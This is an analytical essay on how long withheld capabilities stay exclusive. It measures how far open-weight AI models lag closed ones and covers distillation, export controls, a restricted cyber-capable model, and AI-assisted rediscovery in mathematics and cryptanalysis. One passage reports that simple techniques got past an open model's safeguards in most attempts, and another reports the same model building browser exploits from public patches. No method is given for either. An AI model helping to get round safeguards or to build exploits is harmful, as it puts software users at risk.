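Some reproductions also depended on weights that the original's makers had released. The review *Advances in AI for Protein Structure Prediction* describes OpenFold as equal to AlphaFold 2 when trained from scratch, but a good part of OpenFold's training data was structures predicted by AlphaFold 2. *OpenProteinSet* (2023) explains that the team used the original weights to predict structures for about 270,000 proteins because training its own model for that step would have cost too much. Boltz-1 then trained on OpenFold's collection, so it too learned partly from AlphaFold 2. If DeepMind had never released those weights, both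 projects would have needed more time or money.

The same question applies to R1. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, a practice called distillation. DeepSeek has denied doing so deliberately, but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data contained text written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it, and other teams have since got similar results with the method DeepSeek published. Still, a lag measured while the original is on sale is weak evidence of how long the same team would need if the original had never been available.

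### What has changed since GPT-3

The early reproductions came from students and volunteers using donated computers. The recent ones come mostly from companies that release open models as part of their business, or from consortia with industry funding. These groups are already willing to attempt reproductions, so the lag depends less on finding someone willing to try than it did in 2020.

Developers also publish less. In every case Cottier studied, the developer had disclosed its model's design and training settings, but he put the chance that the leading laboratories would become more closed at 70%. OpenAI's decision not to publish these details for o1 was consistent with that forecast. Yet an open model matched o1 after 4.3 months, compared with 23 months for GPT-3, which suggests that the number of well-equipped followers mattered more than the lack of published details. Matching o1 was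 also easier because its method required relatively little computing power once a team had a strong model to start from. A capability that needed a far larger training run would require much more of the followers' resources.

Old results have become very cheap to reproduce. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported, in a post quoted by Willison, that he had trained a model that beat GPT-2 on a combined score for about $73 of computing.

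## How far behind are downloadable models today, and why?

Each of those reproductions matched a single result. Researchers estimate how long a leading developer stays ahead in general by comparing the best open-weight models with the best closed ones across many tasks. In late 2026 the open-weight models were probably three to seven months behind, although individual estimates range from two to ten months.

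### One crossing, step by step

Researchers usually measure the lag as the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model first reaching it. The research group Epoch AI publishes suitable scores in its Capabilities Index, which combines benchmarks into one scale. On its figures from May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 150 on 7 August 2025. The open-weight GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 149.9 in early April 2026, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 passed 150 on 20 April with 151.6. The lag at 150 was therefore almost eight and a half months.

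If the threshold is 151, GPT-5 falls short, and the lag is counted from the release of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 in November 2025. That gives a lag of only five months. Raising the threshold by one point thus shortens the lag by more than three months, yet one point is well within the margin of error (Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159). A single crossing is therefore weak evidence of the lag, and a useful estimate has to average many of them.

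### What the measurements found

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that downloadable models lagged by an average of three months on its index. In May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months, or eight points. The four-month figure may be too low, because Epoch AI compared the eight points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to go from the first to the second.

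In July 2026 two government bodies examined GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On cybersecurity tasks, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model's cybersecurity skills. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6. On simulated company networks, which a model has to break into over many steps, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. AISI trusts the seven-month figure less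 because it had few networks and could not tell whether the model lacked security skill or lost track of a long task.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October 2026. It scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

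The most recent general estimate is shorter, at about three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated it from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

In a 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks, open models were four to six months behind on public tests, whose questions anyone can read, and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

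| Date | Measured by | Tasks | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | Epoch AI | Combined index | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Combined index | 4 months |
| 2026 | – | 17 benchmarks, public tests | 4–6 months |
| 2026 | – | 17 benchmarks, private tests | 8–10 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Overall ability | 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Cybersecurity | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
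| Sept 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture photographs | 7 months |
| Oct 2026 | Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Dec 2026 | Raschka | Artificial Analysis index | 3 months |

### Why the estimates disagree

Public tests make open models look better than they are, probably because test questions leak into their training data or because developers train them on very similar tasks. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, which would make it two months behind at most. CAISI checked this with a private benchmark in which a model rewrites programs in another programming language. GLM-5.2 passed 42% of the hidden checks, Opus 4.8 passed 61% and GPT-5.5 passed 78%. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than even Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a public test of school mathematics and Opus 4.8 scored 97.1%, but every model scores close to 100% on that test, so it can't show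 which is ahead.

Private tests could make closed models look further ahead than they are. OpenAI has had access to questions from one private mathematics benchmark, and testing any closed model requires sending the questions to its developer's servers.

Poor hosting can also lower an open model's score. Testers who want to protect private questions often pay an outside company to run the model, and a faulty installation can make it perform worse without anyone noticing. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and confirming that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open models because it did not tune its set-up for them.

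All these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's public release, but its developer has had the model for longer. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. With a delay that long, a model four months behind the public frontier would be eleven months behind what the leading developer already had.

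The lag also depends on the date it is measured. Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November and 93 days by Raschka's December count, although neither model had changed. It grows daily until someone releases a better open model.

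These gaps are also measured only after open models catch up, so they leave out any lead that closed models still hold. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on Raschka's index, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, scored 337. Nobody yet knows how long open models will take to reach 368.

Finally, the choice of benchmarks can change the ranking. Raschka found that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in late July. The same model beat Claude Fable 5, then only seven weeks old, on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose. They still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better software around it and partly because developers can train a model to do well on public benchmarks.

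A reasonable estimate is that downloadable models are about five months behind in general ability. The gap could be three months on tasks like those in public benchmarks, and eight or more on tasks that developers have had no chance to practise.

### Is the gap closing?

Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis argue that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI. They divide language models into three eras and use different benchmarks for each. In the first, open models overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 17 months after its release. In the second, they caught up with o1 in 8.5 months. In the third, which began with Claude Opus 4.5 and models that carry out long tasks by themselves, they caught up in 4.8 months.

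The pattern is less regular than it looks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out soon after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same benchmarks, and open models took six months to pass it. The middle figure also depends on which benchmarks are used. DeepSeek-R1 fell about 12 points short of o1 on the SemiAnalysis benchmarks, so the lag there is measured to DeepSeek's May 2025 update of the model. On Raschka's index, the original R1 matched o1 at release, which makes the lag half as long.

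Other evidence is mixed on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Across the 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest when R1 appeared in January 2025 and then grew. AISI found that the cybersecurity gap narrowed between 2025 and July 2026, and in December 2026 it reported that the gap had "broadly held" since July (AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, once thought that open models had always been 6 to 18 months behind (Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*), but he revised his estimate to 3 to 5 months after the release of Kimi K3.

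The lag seems to move in cycles. A closed developer introduces a new kind of model and pulls ahead, then others work out how it was done and narrow the gap. Cloutier and colleagues describe this cycle, and it fits the data better than a steady halving does. Three eras are too few to predict with confidence that the next catch-up will take two or three months.

### Competing with a tenth of the computing power

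The lag is surprisingly short, given that the followers have far less computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

A rough calculation shows how much this should matter. Suppose the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every T months. A follower has 1/R as much computing power as the leader, but has found some extra saving that lets it manage with 1/e as much. Then

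lag ≈ T × log₂(R / e)

T was about eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power and no extra saving (R = 10, e = 1) would be 27 months behind. For the follower to be only five months behind, e would have to be about 6.5. If T has since fallen to four months, e would have to be about four for the same five-month lag.

Two models in Epoch AI's data fit this quite well. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eleventh of Epoch AI's admittedly speculative figure for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150. General progress at the older rate would have cut the operations needed by a factor of about 1.6 over that period, so Moonshot must have found a further reduction of roughly sevenfold somewhere.

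Epoch AI considered three possible sources of followers' progress: their own inventions, ideas copied from the leaders, and distillation. Each helps a follower catch up only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

Their developers' own inventions probably don't explain why downloadable models aren't further behind. A shortage of chips pushes developers to use computing power efficiently, and DeepSeek has produced several influential techniques. But testing an idea also takes computing power, and leading laboratories use most of theirs for experiments. They can also pay researchers more. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most of the largest advances, including reasoning models, came from the companies with the most computing power.

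Copying helps more, since a follower can skip the research that led nowhere. But leaders copy followers too, and more easily when the followers publish their work. Copying also takes time, because even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would have to train a new model. Epoch AI supposes this might take three months, which is most of the measured lag. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has evidently not spared them the work of finding out what succeeds.

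Epoch AI thinks distillation helps followers the most, because leaders have no stronger model to learn from. It guesses the saving is several-fold but less than tenfold. A follower that also copied some ideas might reach the 6.5-fold saving that the calculation requires.

### How much do followers owe to distillation?

Small experiments show that distillation works but has limits. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several smaller models. On a mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI also warns that distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their makers had in mind but worse on other tasks.

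Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, though it sells a competing product and has an interest in the accusation. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. Lambert thought 100 billion tokens could noticeably improve the later stages of a model's training.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the main evidence against a large role for distillation. Lambert concluded in Interconnects that distillation had contributed relatively little to it, but this is an informed guess, because he had met some of the team but could not see their training data. Moonshot had changed the model's design and improved its training data and methods, and it reported that K3 got about 2.5 times as much out of its computing power as Kimi K2 had. That gain is smaller than the saving the company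 needed, and the leaders were improving their methods at the same time.

American companies later strengthened their defences against distillation, and Chinese developers released no major flagship model for more than two months. Critics took this as proof that the Chinese developers could not manage without copying. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a clear improvement on K3. The Chinese columnist 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, called it the most direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation, and repeated Moonshot's statement that K3's gains came from the company's own designs.

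The release refutes the word "entirely" but doesn't rule out a large contribution from distillation. Moonshot could have used data gathered before the American companies tightened their defences, and nobody outside those companies knows how well the defences work. Lambert's two judgements are compatible in any case, because distillation may have saved some followers a good deal of money without being the reason they could build strong models at all.

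Even a follower that distils freely has to do part of the work itself, because models learn to reason and carry out long tasks largely by trial and error, which requires practice environments and a lot of computing power. A leader can also deny followers access to its best model by selling it only to selected customers or not selling it at all.

### What chip controls have changed

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Since 2022, the United States has received 72% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide, and China has received about 10% (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). China's shortage of computing power has affected companies such as Moonshot, which stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it could not serve them all (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*).

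The effect of export controls on the lag is harder to find. Chinese companies have had fewer customers to serve than American ones, so they could put a larger share of their chips into training. They have also smuggled chips and rented computing power through cloud services. Epoch AI found that the compute gap had not grown dramatically up to April 2026, and thought this was why the capability gap had stayed roughly constant. It expected export controls to keep the lag from shrinking much for two or three years, and American data centres then under construction could widen it. Z.ai's chief executive had already said the gap might be growing.

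Amazon is an American company, so chip controls don't restrict it. Its Ergo was the best American open-weight model in December 2026, but Raschka put it 177 days behind the closed frontier, nearly twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Access to chips is evidently not enough, since a company must also choose to put its best work into a model it will give away. The American companies with the strongest models mostly sell theirs instead.

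### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, because the model could find and exploit software flaws with little human help. The company expected other models to gain the same ability and wanted to give defenders a head start.

Anthropic was the only company with such a model for at most about three weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and AISI counts the two models' advances that month among the largest it has seen in cybersecurity. CAISI tested both models with their outer safeguards switched off. Mythos Preview was clearly better at building working attacks, scoring 57% to GPT-5.5's 41%. GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead on a set of security puzzles, 71% to 66%. OpenAI could hardly have copied a model of this size in three weeks, so this was another simultaneous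 discovery.

GPT-5.5 was also on general sale, so the public could buy a broadly comparable model within the same month, though with safeguards meant to block misuse. Anthropic began selling its own model of this class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, about two months after the restricted launch, also with safeguards.

Open-weight models took longer. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August, about four months after Mythos Preview. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on one cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3*, 2026). It reported 54% on the attack-building benchmark, close to the 57% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, though Z.ai and CAISI may have run the test differently.

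Anthropic's researchers agreed that the head start was over, writing on 29 September that models with similar abilities "have now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). In their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They were assessing a competitor's product, but CAISI and AISI had already pointed out that users can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model.

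Epoch AI's index is less clear about whether GLM-5.3 fully matched Mythos Preview. In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, or late March to late April. It could therefore be level with Mythos Preview or slightly behind it.

In November, AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to perform about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, although neither model completed the hardest network that AISI tried. Mythos 5 dates from June, so the lag was about five months. Kimi K3.1 Pro's general score also equalled that of Fable 5.1, which is newer than Mythos 5. Scaling01's projection that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027 was therefore probably too late, though the projection used a different index.

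Defenders therefore had about four months before a downloadable model caught up if GLM-5.3 counts as a match, or about seven months if only Kimi K3.1 Pro does. OpenAI also kept GPT-5.5's weights private. If it had released them, Anthropic's restriction would have given defenders three weeks.

The organisations in Project Glasswing used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Finding a flaw protects users only after the software's maker has written a fix and they have installed it, and the fix itself can reveal the flaw to attackers. In a test that Epoch AI published in October, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users.

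That same month brought so many disclosures of critical flaws that people began to call it "Black October". In July, Lambert had written that even an open-weight Mythos would do relatively minor harm. He reconsidered in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), which describes emergency security teams under strain and a rise in reported flaws that will take a long time to level off. Some of that rise is good, because defenders have to find flaws before they can fix them. But that work was still far from finished when the first comparable open-weight models came out.

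## How long should a suppressed capability be expected to stay away?

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, nobody could know that defenders would have four to seven months before a downloadable model caught up. In earlier cases, the lag ranged from days to fourteen centuries, but the range is much narrower among cases of the same kind.

| Class | Typical lag | Spread | Cases | Basis | Quality |
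|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI frontier in general, to the best downloadable model | 5 months | 2–10 months | 10 estimates | Spread measured, typical value judged | Fair |
| Withheld AI results, to a downloadable match | 6 months | 4–23 months | 9, plus 1 censored | Measured | Fair, but only famous results |
| New industrial products, to a rival's imitation | 3 years | 60% of patented ones within 4 years | 48 | Measured, converted | Fair, but old |
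| Unpublished software flaws | 5 years | 3–12 years | About 4,500 | Spread measured, typical value judged | Good in 2017, now out of date |
| Important ideas | 6.6 years | Unknown | None | Judgement | Poor |
| Secret discoveries in cryptography | 7 and 16 years | 3–16 years | 2 | Measured | Poor |
| A country's first nuclear weapon, after the American one | 8.5 years | 4–24 years | 8 | Measured | Good on dates, but omits failures |
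| Forgotten techniques, from the start of recovery work | 11 years | Under 4 to about 40 years | 5 | Measured, starting dates judged | Poor |
| Ordinary scientific ideas | 23–34 years | Up to about 70 years | Thousands of papers | Measured, converted | Fair |

The typical values are medians or half-lives, except in cryptography, where both secrets are listed because there are only two. For AI results, the time is counted from the announcement, for cryptography from the secret discovery, and for forgotten techniques from when somebody began trying to recover them.

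The class a new case belongs to gives a starting estimate of how long the capability will stay away. For a withheld AI model whose developer has several well-funded rivals, six months is a sensible first guess, and a range of three months to two years should cover about four cases in five. That range is a judgement, because nine cases are too few to estimate it precisely.

### Which cases go missing

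These figures make lost techniques look more recoverable than they are, because they only cover cases that somebody noticed, and a forgotten technique usually enters the record when someone recovers it. In *Technically Lost*, the essayist criticalmaas looked for techniques that nobody has recovered or equalled and found only one, the Electronium, an early electronic instrument that generated its own music. But nobody can count the crafts that left no trace. Printers in the medieval Middle East worked with cast tin plates for about five centuries, and their craft disappeared so completely that historians only recently learned it had existed.

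The list is also short because criticalmaas excludes techniques whose results people can now get in another way, such as Greek fire, the Byzantine navy's incendiary weapon. Nobody knows its recipe, but later weapons surpassed it. Excluding such techniques is right for anyone who fears the result, though a historian who wants the recipe would still count Greek fire as lost.

Lists of lost capabilities also include some that never existed. Archimedes supposedly set ships on fire with focused sunlight, but this probably never worked. A researcher who counted the centuries since then as time to rediscovery would overestimate how long lost capabilities stay lost.

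Simultaneous discoveries have the opposite problem, because people collect the famous ones. Clancy describes a study that found 10,927 pairs of biomedical papers that seemed to report the same discovery, in a database of 29.3 million papers. That is one pair for about every 2,700 papers, though the true share is higher because the method misses many pairs. Forecasts therefore depend on how important the idea is. If Clancy's illustrative 10% annual chance of rediscovery is right for important ideas, an abandoned one has only a 12% chance of staying undiscovered for 20 years, whereas an ordinary idea has better than even odds.

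Reconstructions can also happen in secret, as several replications of GPT-2 did, which makes lags look longer than they were.

Finally, a long gap before a capability is recovered may reflect a lack of effort rather than difficulty. A letter in cipher sent to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809 went unread for over 200 years, until an engineer named Carter Church solved it in six hours with an AI model in 2026. He told AFP, in The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), that the old methods would have worked too, perhaps in weeks, but that historians had more important things to do.

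We have no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. For AI results, the largest error probably comes from their fame, so six months is likely too short an estimate for an obscure AI capability that few companies want. For forgotten techniques, the record is too sparse to tell which error is larger.

### Counting the cases that have not ended

Researchers can correct for censored cases if they know about them. Suppose ten governments each suppress a capability on the same day, and a researcher checks on all ten after five years. Five have returned, after 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 3.5 years. The other five are still away. If the hazard is constant, the best estimate of it is

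h = number of returns / total years of waiting

The total should include the years spent waiting for capabilities that did not return. The five that returned took a combined 10 years, and the five that did not return add another 25 years.

| Treatment of the five still away | Returns | Years of waiting | Hazard per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 5 | 10 | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
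| Pretend they returned at year 5 | 10 | 35 | 0.29 | 2.4 years |
| Count them as still away | 5 | 35 | 0.14 | 4.9 years |

Leaving out the censored cases makes the estimated half-life less than a third of what it should be. The mistake is easy to catch here. If the half-life were 1.4 years, fewer than one of the ten capabilities should still be away after five years, but five are. In real collections the missing cases are often unknown, so this check isn't possible.

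Even the correct estimate is rough. With only five returns, a 95% interval for the half-life runs from about two years to fifteen.

The same correction raises the estimated half-life for withheld AI results from five and a half months to seven. The nine downloadable matches took about 72 months in total, which gives the lower figure. The higher figure includes one censored case, AlphaFold 3's performance on antibodies, which nobody had matched after at least 19 months. A constant hazard also fits the early months badly. None of the nine matches appeared in under four months, because followers need time to train a model even if they quickly understand what to do.

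### What moves an estimate

The class average is only a starting estimate, which should be adjusted for several features of the case. Demand matters most, since a capability that nobody urgently needs, like binary alloy while stocks lasted, can go many years without being rebuilt.

Physical inputs set a minimum lag. If a product needs a new factory that takes four years to build, it can't return in three. Cost determines how many groups can try to reconstruct a capability. In computing, this cost falls quickly, as it did for GPT-2, so a forecast for a software capability should assume that the chance of reconstruction in a given year, if it hasn't happened yet, rises from year to year.

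Knowing that a capability has already been achieved may roughly double the chance that someone rediscovers it in a given year, if Cottier's guess about how much GPT-3 sped up DeepMind is right. There is no better estimate for AI.

The effect of surviving documents and people is harder to estimate. Cottier's estimates for GPT-3's training code suggest that documents help inexperienced teams most, but documents can also mislead, as Pakistan's stolen centrifuge plans did. If documents have survived, a forecaster should shorten the estimate a little, and by more if someone who worked on the original can explain them.

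The number of capable seekers is the easiest factor to put into a formula, because the hazards of independent groups add up.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a company withholds an AI model, and five rivals have the staff and computing power to build something equivalent. A forecaster judges that each rival, working alone, would have an 18% chance of success within a year. That corresponds to a hazard of 0.2 a year, since 1 − exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.18. If the five work independently, then

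joint hazard = 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 per year

expected wait = 1 / 1.0 = 1 year

half-life = 0.69 / 1.0 ≈ 0.69 years, or about eight months

The expected wait is longer than the half-life because a few very long waits pull up the average. The chance that the capability is still away is 37% after one year and 14% after two. If each rival's hazard is 0.1, the joint hazard falls to 0.5, the expected wait doubles to two years and the half-life to almost 17 months.

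The minimum time needed to rebuild the capability adds to the half-life. If a rival that knew exactly what to do would still need three months to train the model, the half-life becomes about eleven months from the announcement.

The forecaster does not really know that the joint hazard is 1.0. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2.0. The chance that the capability is still away after three years is then

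½ × exp(−1.5) + ½ × exp(−6) ≈ 11%

With a known hazard of 1.0, it would be 5%. Uncertainty about the hazard therefore makes both very long and very short suppressions more likely than the central estimate implies.

How the joint hazard is divided among rivals also matters. If one rival has a hazard of 0.8 and the other four have 0.05 each, the total is still 1.0 and the forecast is unchanged. But stopping the strong rival would lengthen the half-life from eight months to three and a half years, while stopping a weak one would add about two weeks.

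For the same reason, it is a mistake to forecast from the average follower's trend. When scaling01 forecast when a Chinese model would equal Mythos Preview, Moonshot's trend gave a date of 23 December 2026, more than two months earlier than the trend for all Chinese models. The 90% interval for Moonshot began on 7 November, three days after the company released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's trend therefore came closer than the national one, though this is only a rough check because the forecast used a different scale from the tests of that model.

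### When every team waits for the same thing

The worked forecast is wrong if one obstacle can stop all five teams at once, such as a shortage of a particular chip, a law that binds all of them, or a wrong idea that the whole field shares, like the tainted-meat theory of scurvy.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that all five rivals need a new chip that nobody can deliver for two years. Otherwise they proceed as before. The chance that the capability is still away after two years is then

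0.4 + 0.6 × exp(−2) ≈ 48%

With five rival teams, the chance of a two-year wait is 48%, compared with 14% if the teams were independent. The expected wait is 1.8 years instead of 1, and the half-life is about 21 months instead of eight. Doubling the number of teams to ten lowers the chance of a two-year wait only to 41%, whereas it would fall to 2% if the teams were independent.

Controlling a shared input can therefore be more effective than stopping individual teams, as long as nobody finds a substitute. DeepSeek and Moonshot found a partial substitute for additional chips by using the ones they had more efficiently.

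A leak, a published method or a better general-purpose tool can also raise every team's chance of success at once, so that several teams reconstruct the capability close together after a long period in which none did. AI models are now one of these general-purpose tools.

### Do AI systems now shorten the wait?

The historical ciphers are the largest set of recoveries made with AI so far. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers. In mid-October 2026 he told AFP that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. The half-life of an entry in that period was therefore about a month at most, although the ciphers had resisted solution or escaped attention for generations. Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and others used Anthropic models.

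The change came partly because attempts now took less human effort. Church said that he needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking, and that "what AI mostly brings is persistence". A model can work for hours on a letter that no historian would give two weeks to. AI therefore removed a lot of the time when nobody was working on a problem, as well as some of the difficulty, so forecasters can no longer count on an old problem staying unsolved just because it is dull.

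The rate will not last, because the easier ciphers are solved first. Tomokiyo expects some of the rest to remain unsolved for years because there is too little related material to work from. Some of the claimed solutions may also be wrong. *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (Schneier, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a 370-year-old puzzle in 44 minutes, but one of Schneier's readers linked to a document disputing the solution.

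Reconstruction can depend heavily on surviving documents. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra broke a German army message from July 1941, enciphered on an Enigma machine, after apparently finding a researcher's note about related messages in a German archive, posted in July 2026. Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, regards noticing this material as the real breakthrough. He expects AI to do well where experts have already defined the problem, the data are digital and accessible, and an answer can be clearly proved right or wrong. Most of history does not meet the last condition, and neither do many crafts.

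### Proofs that arrive together

Mathematics meets Breen's conditions better than any other field. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that certain formulas have no short recipe made only of additions and multiplications. The releases came about four hours apart according to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, and more than five according to WATTBA's *Ook OpenAI publiceert mogelijk bewijs voor VP ≠ VNP* (2026). After 47 years of failed attempts by others, the two companies found their proofs within a few weeks of each other.

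The proofs are not copies. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that both compress the problem and finish with the same classic type of argument, but they reach different bounds. In Anthropic's proof the number of steps has to grow at least as fast as

exp(c × (log n)^(4/3))

where n is the size of the problem and c is some positive constant. In OpenAI's proof the exponent is 5/4 instead of 4/3, which is a slightly weaker result.

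The two efforts were also not fully independent. According to WATTBA, OpenAI's manuscript cites, for one of its methods, a result that Claude had produced in October. Both companies also had new models of similar strength at about the same time. The similar models and the shared use of the October result explain why the two efforts finished together better than coincidence does.

OpenAI dates its result to 6 November, so the public did not know about it for 17 days. If Anthropic had found its proof in that period and kept it secret, it might have believed that no one else had the answer. Anyone keeping a result secret in a fast-moving field should assume that a rival may already have it.

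### A rumour as an existence proof

A case from September 2026 is closer to a test of reconstruction. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to a question about fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had been using AI models to work on related problems for almost a year. They had a breakthrough on 15 August but did not publish it.

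Willison (2026) pieces together what followed in a post of the same title. On 1 September, OpenAI heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carried a million-dollar prize. It assigned agents using an unreleased model to all the unsolved problems. About 88 hours later, they had solved Navier–Stokes. The reconstruction lag was three weeks from the breakthrough and four days from the rumour.

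The whole effort used about 300 billion output tokens, which Willison estimates would cost $15 million at the public rate for GPT-6 Astra. About 130 billion of those tokens went to Navier–Stokes, which would cost about $6.5 million at the same rate. This was expensive for mathematics, but far less than the cost of a frontier training run.

The rumour contained no method and apparently did not even identify the problem, but it helped persuade OpenAI to spend the money, much as Britain's atomic test persuaded France. OpenAI also wanted to try out a much better model and might have made the attempt soon anyway.

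It is also disputed whether OpenAI knew more than the rumour. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI denies looking at the drafts, but conceded it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of Codex had helped improve its models. The two proofs differ considerably, which is evidence against copying. Still, using a rival's AI tool to develop a result weakens the claim that it was kept secret.

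Willison connects this with software security, where Anil Madhavapeddy has argued that someone with AI agents can now find a flaw after hearing only a rumour of it. If he is right, withholding the details of a capability while announcing that it exists offers less protection than it did when the search required scarce experts.

### How often AI fails

The famous proofs are as biased a sample as any list of famous discoveries, because they include only the successes. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports how many problems were attempted to produce a large batch of results that OpenAI released in October 2026. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 open problems, and the company published results on 372. It counted 63% of those, or about 234, as full solutions, which is 6% of the problems attempted. It soon withdrew three of the proofs.

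Each result took computing power worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost about as much, a full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000. Many groups could afford that, but more than nine in ten of the problems attempted yielded nothing that OpenAI chose to publish.

Rebuilding a suppressed capability should be easier than solving an open problem, since somebody has already shown it can be done. Direct tests of this are scarce. In February 2025 Google described one involving its AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses. José Penadés of Imperial College London gave it a question about how genes pass between species of bacteria. His team had spent about ten years finding the answer and had not yet published it. Within two days the system had ranked the team's answer first among its suggestions. However, a 2023 paper by the same team already contained an important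 part of the answer, so the system did not have to work out all of it.

A convincing test would need a model whose training data end before anyone had the result and contain no related hints. That is very hard to arrange with models trained on much of the internet.

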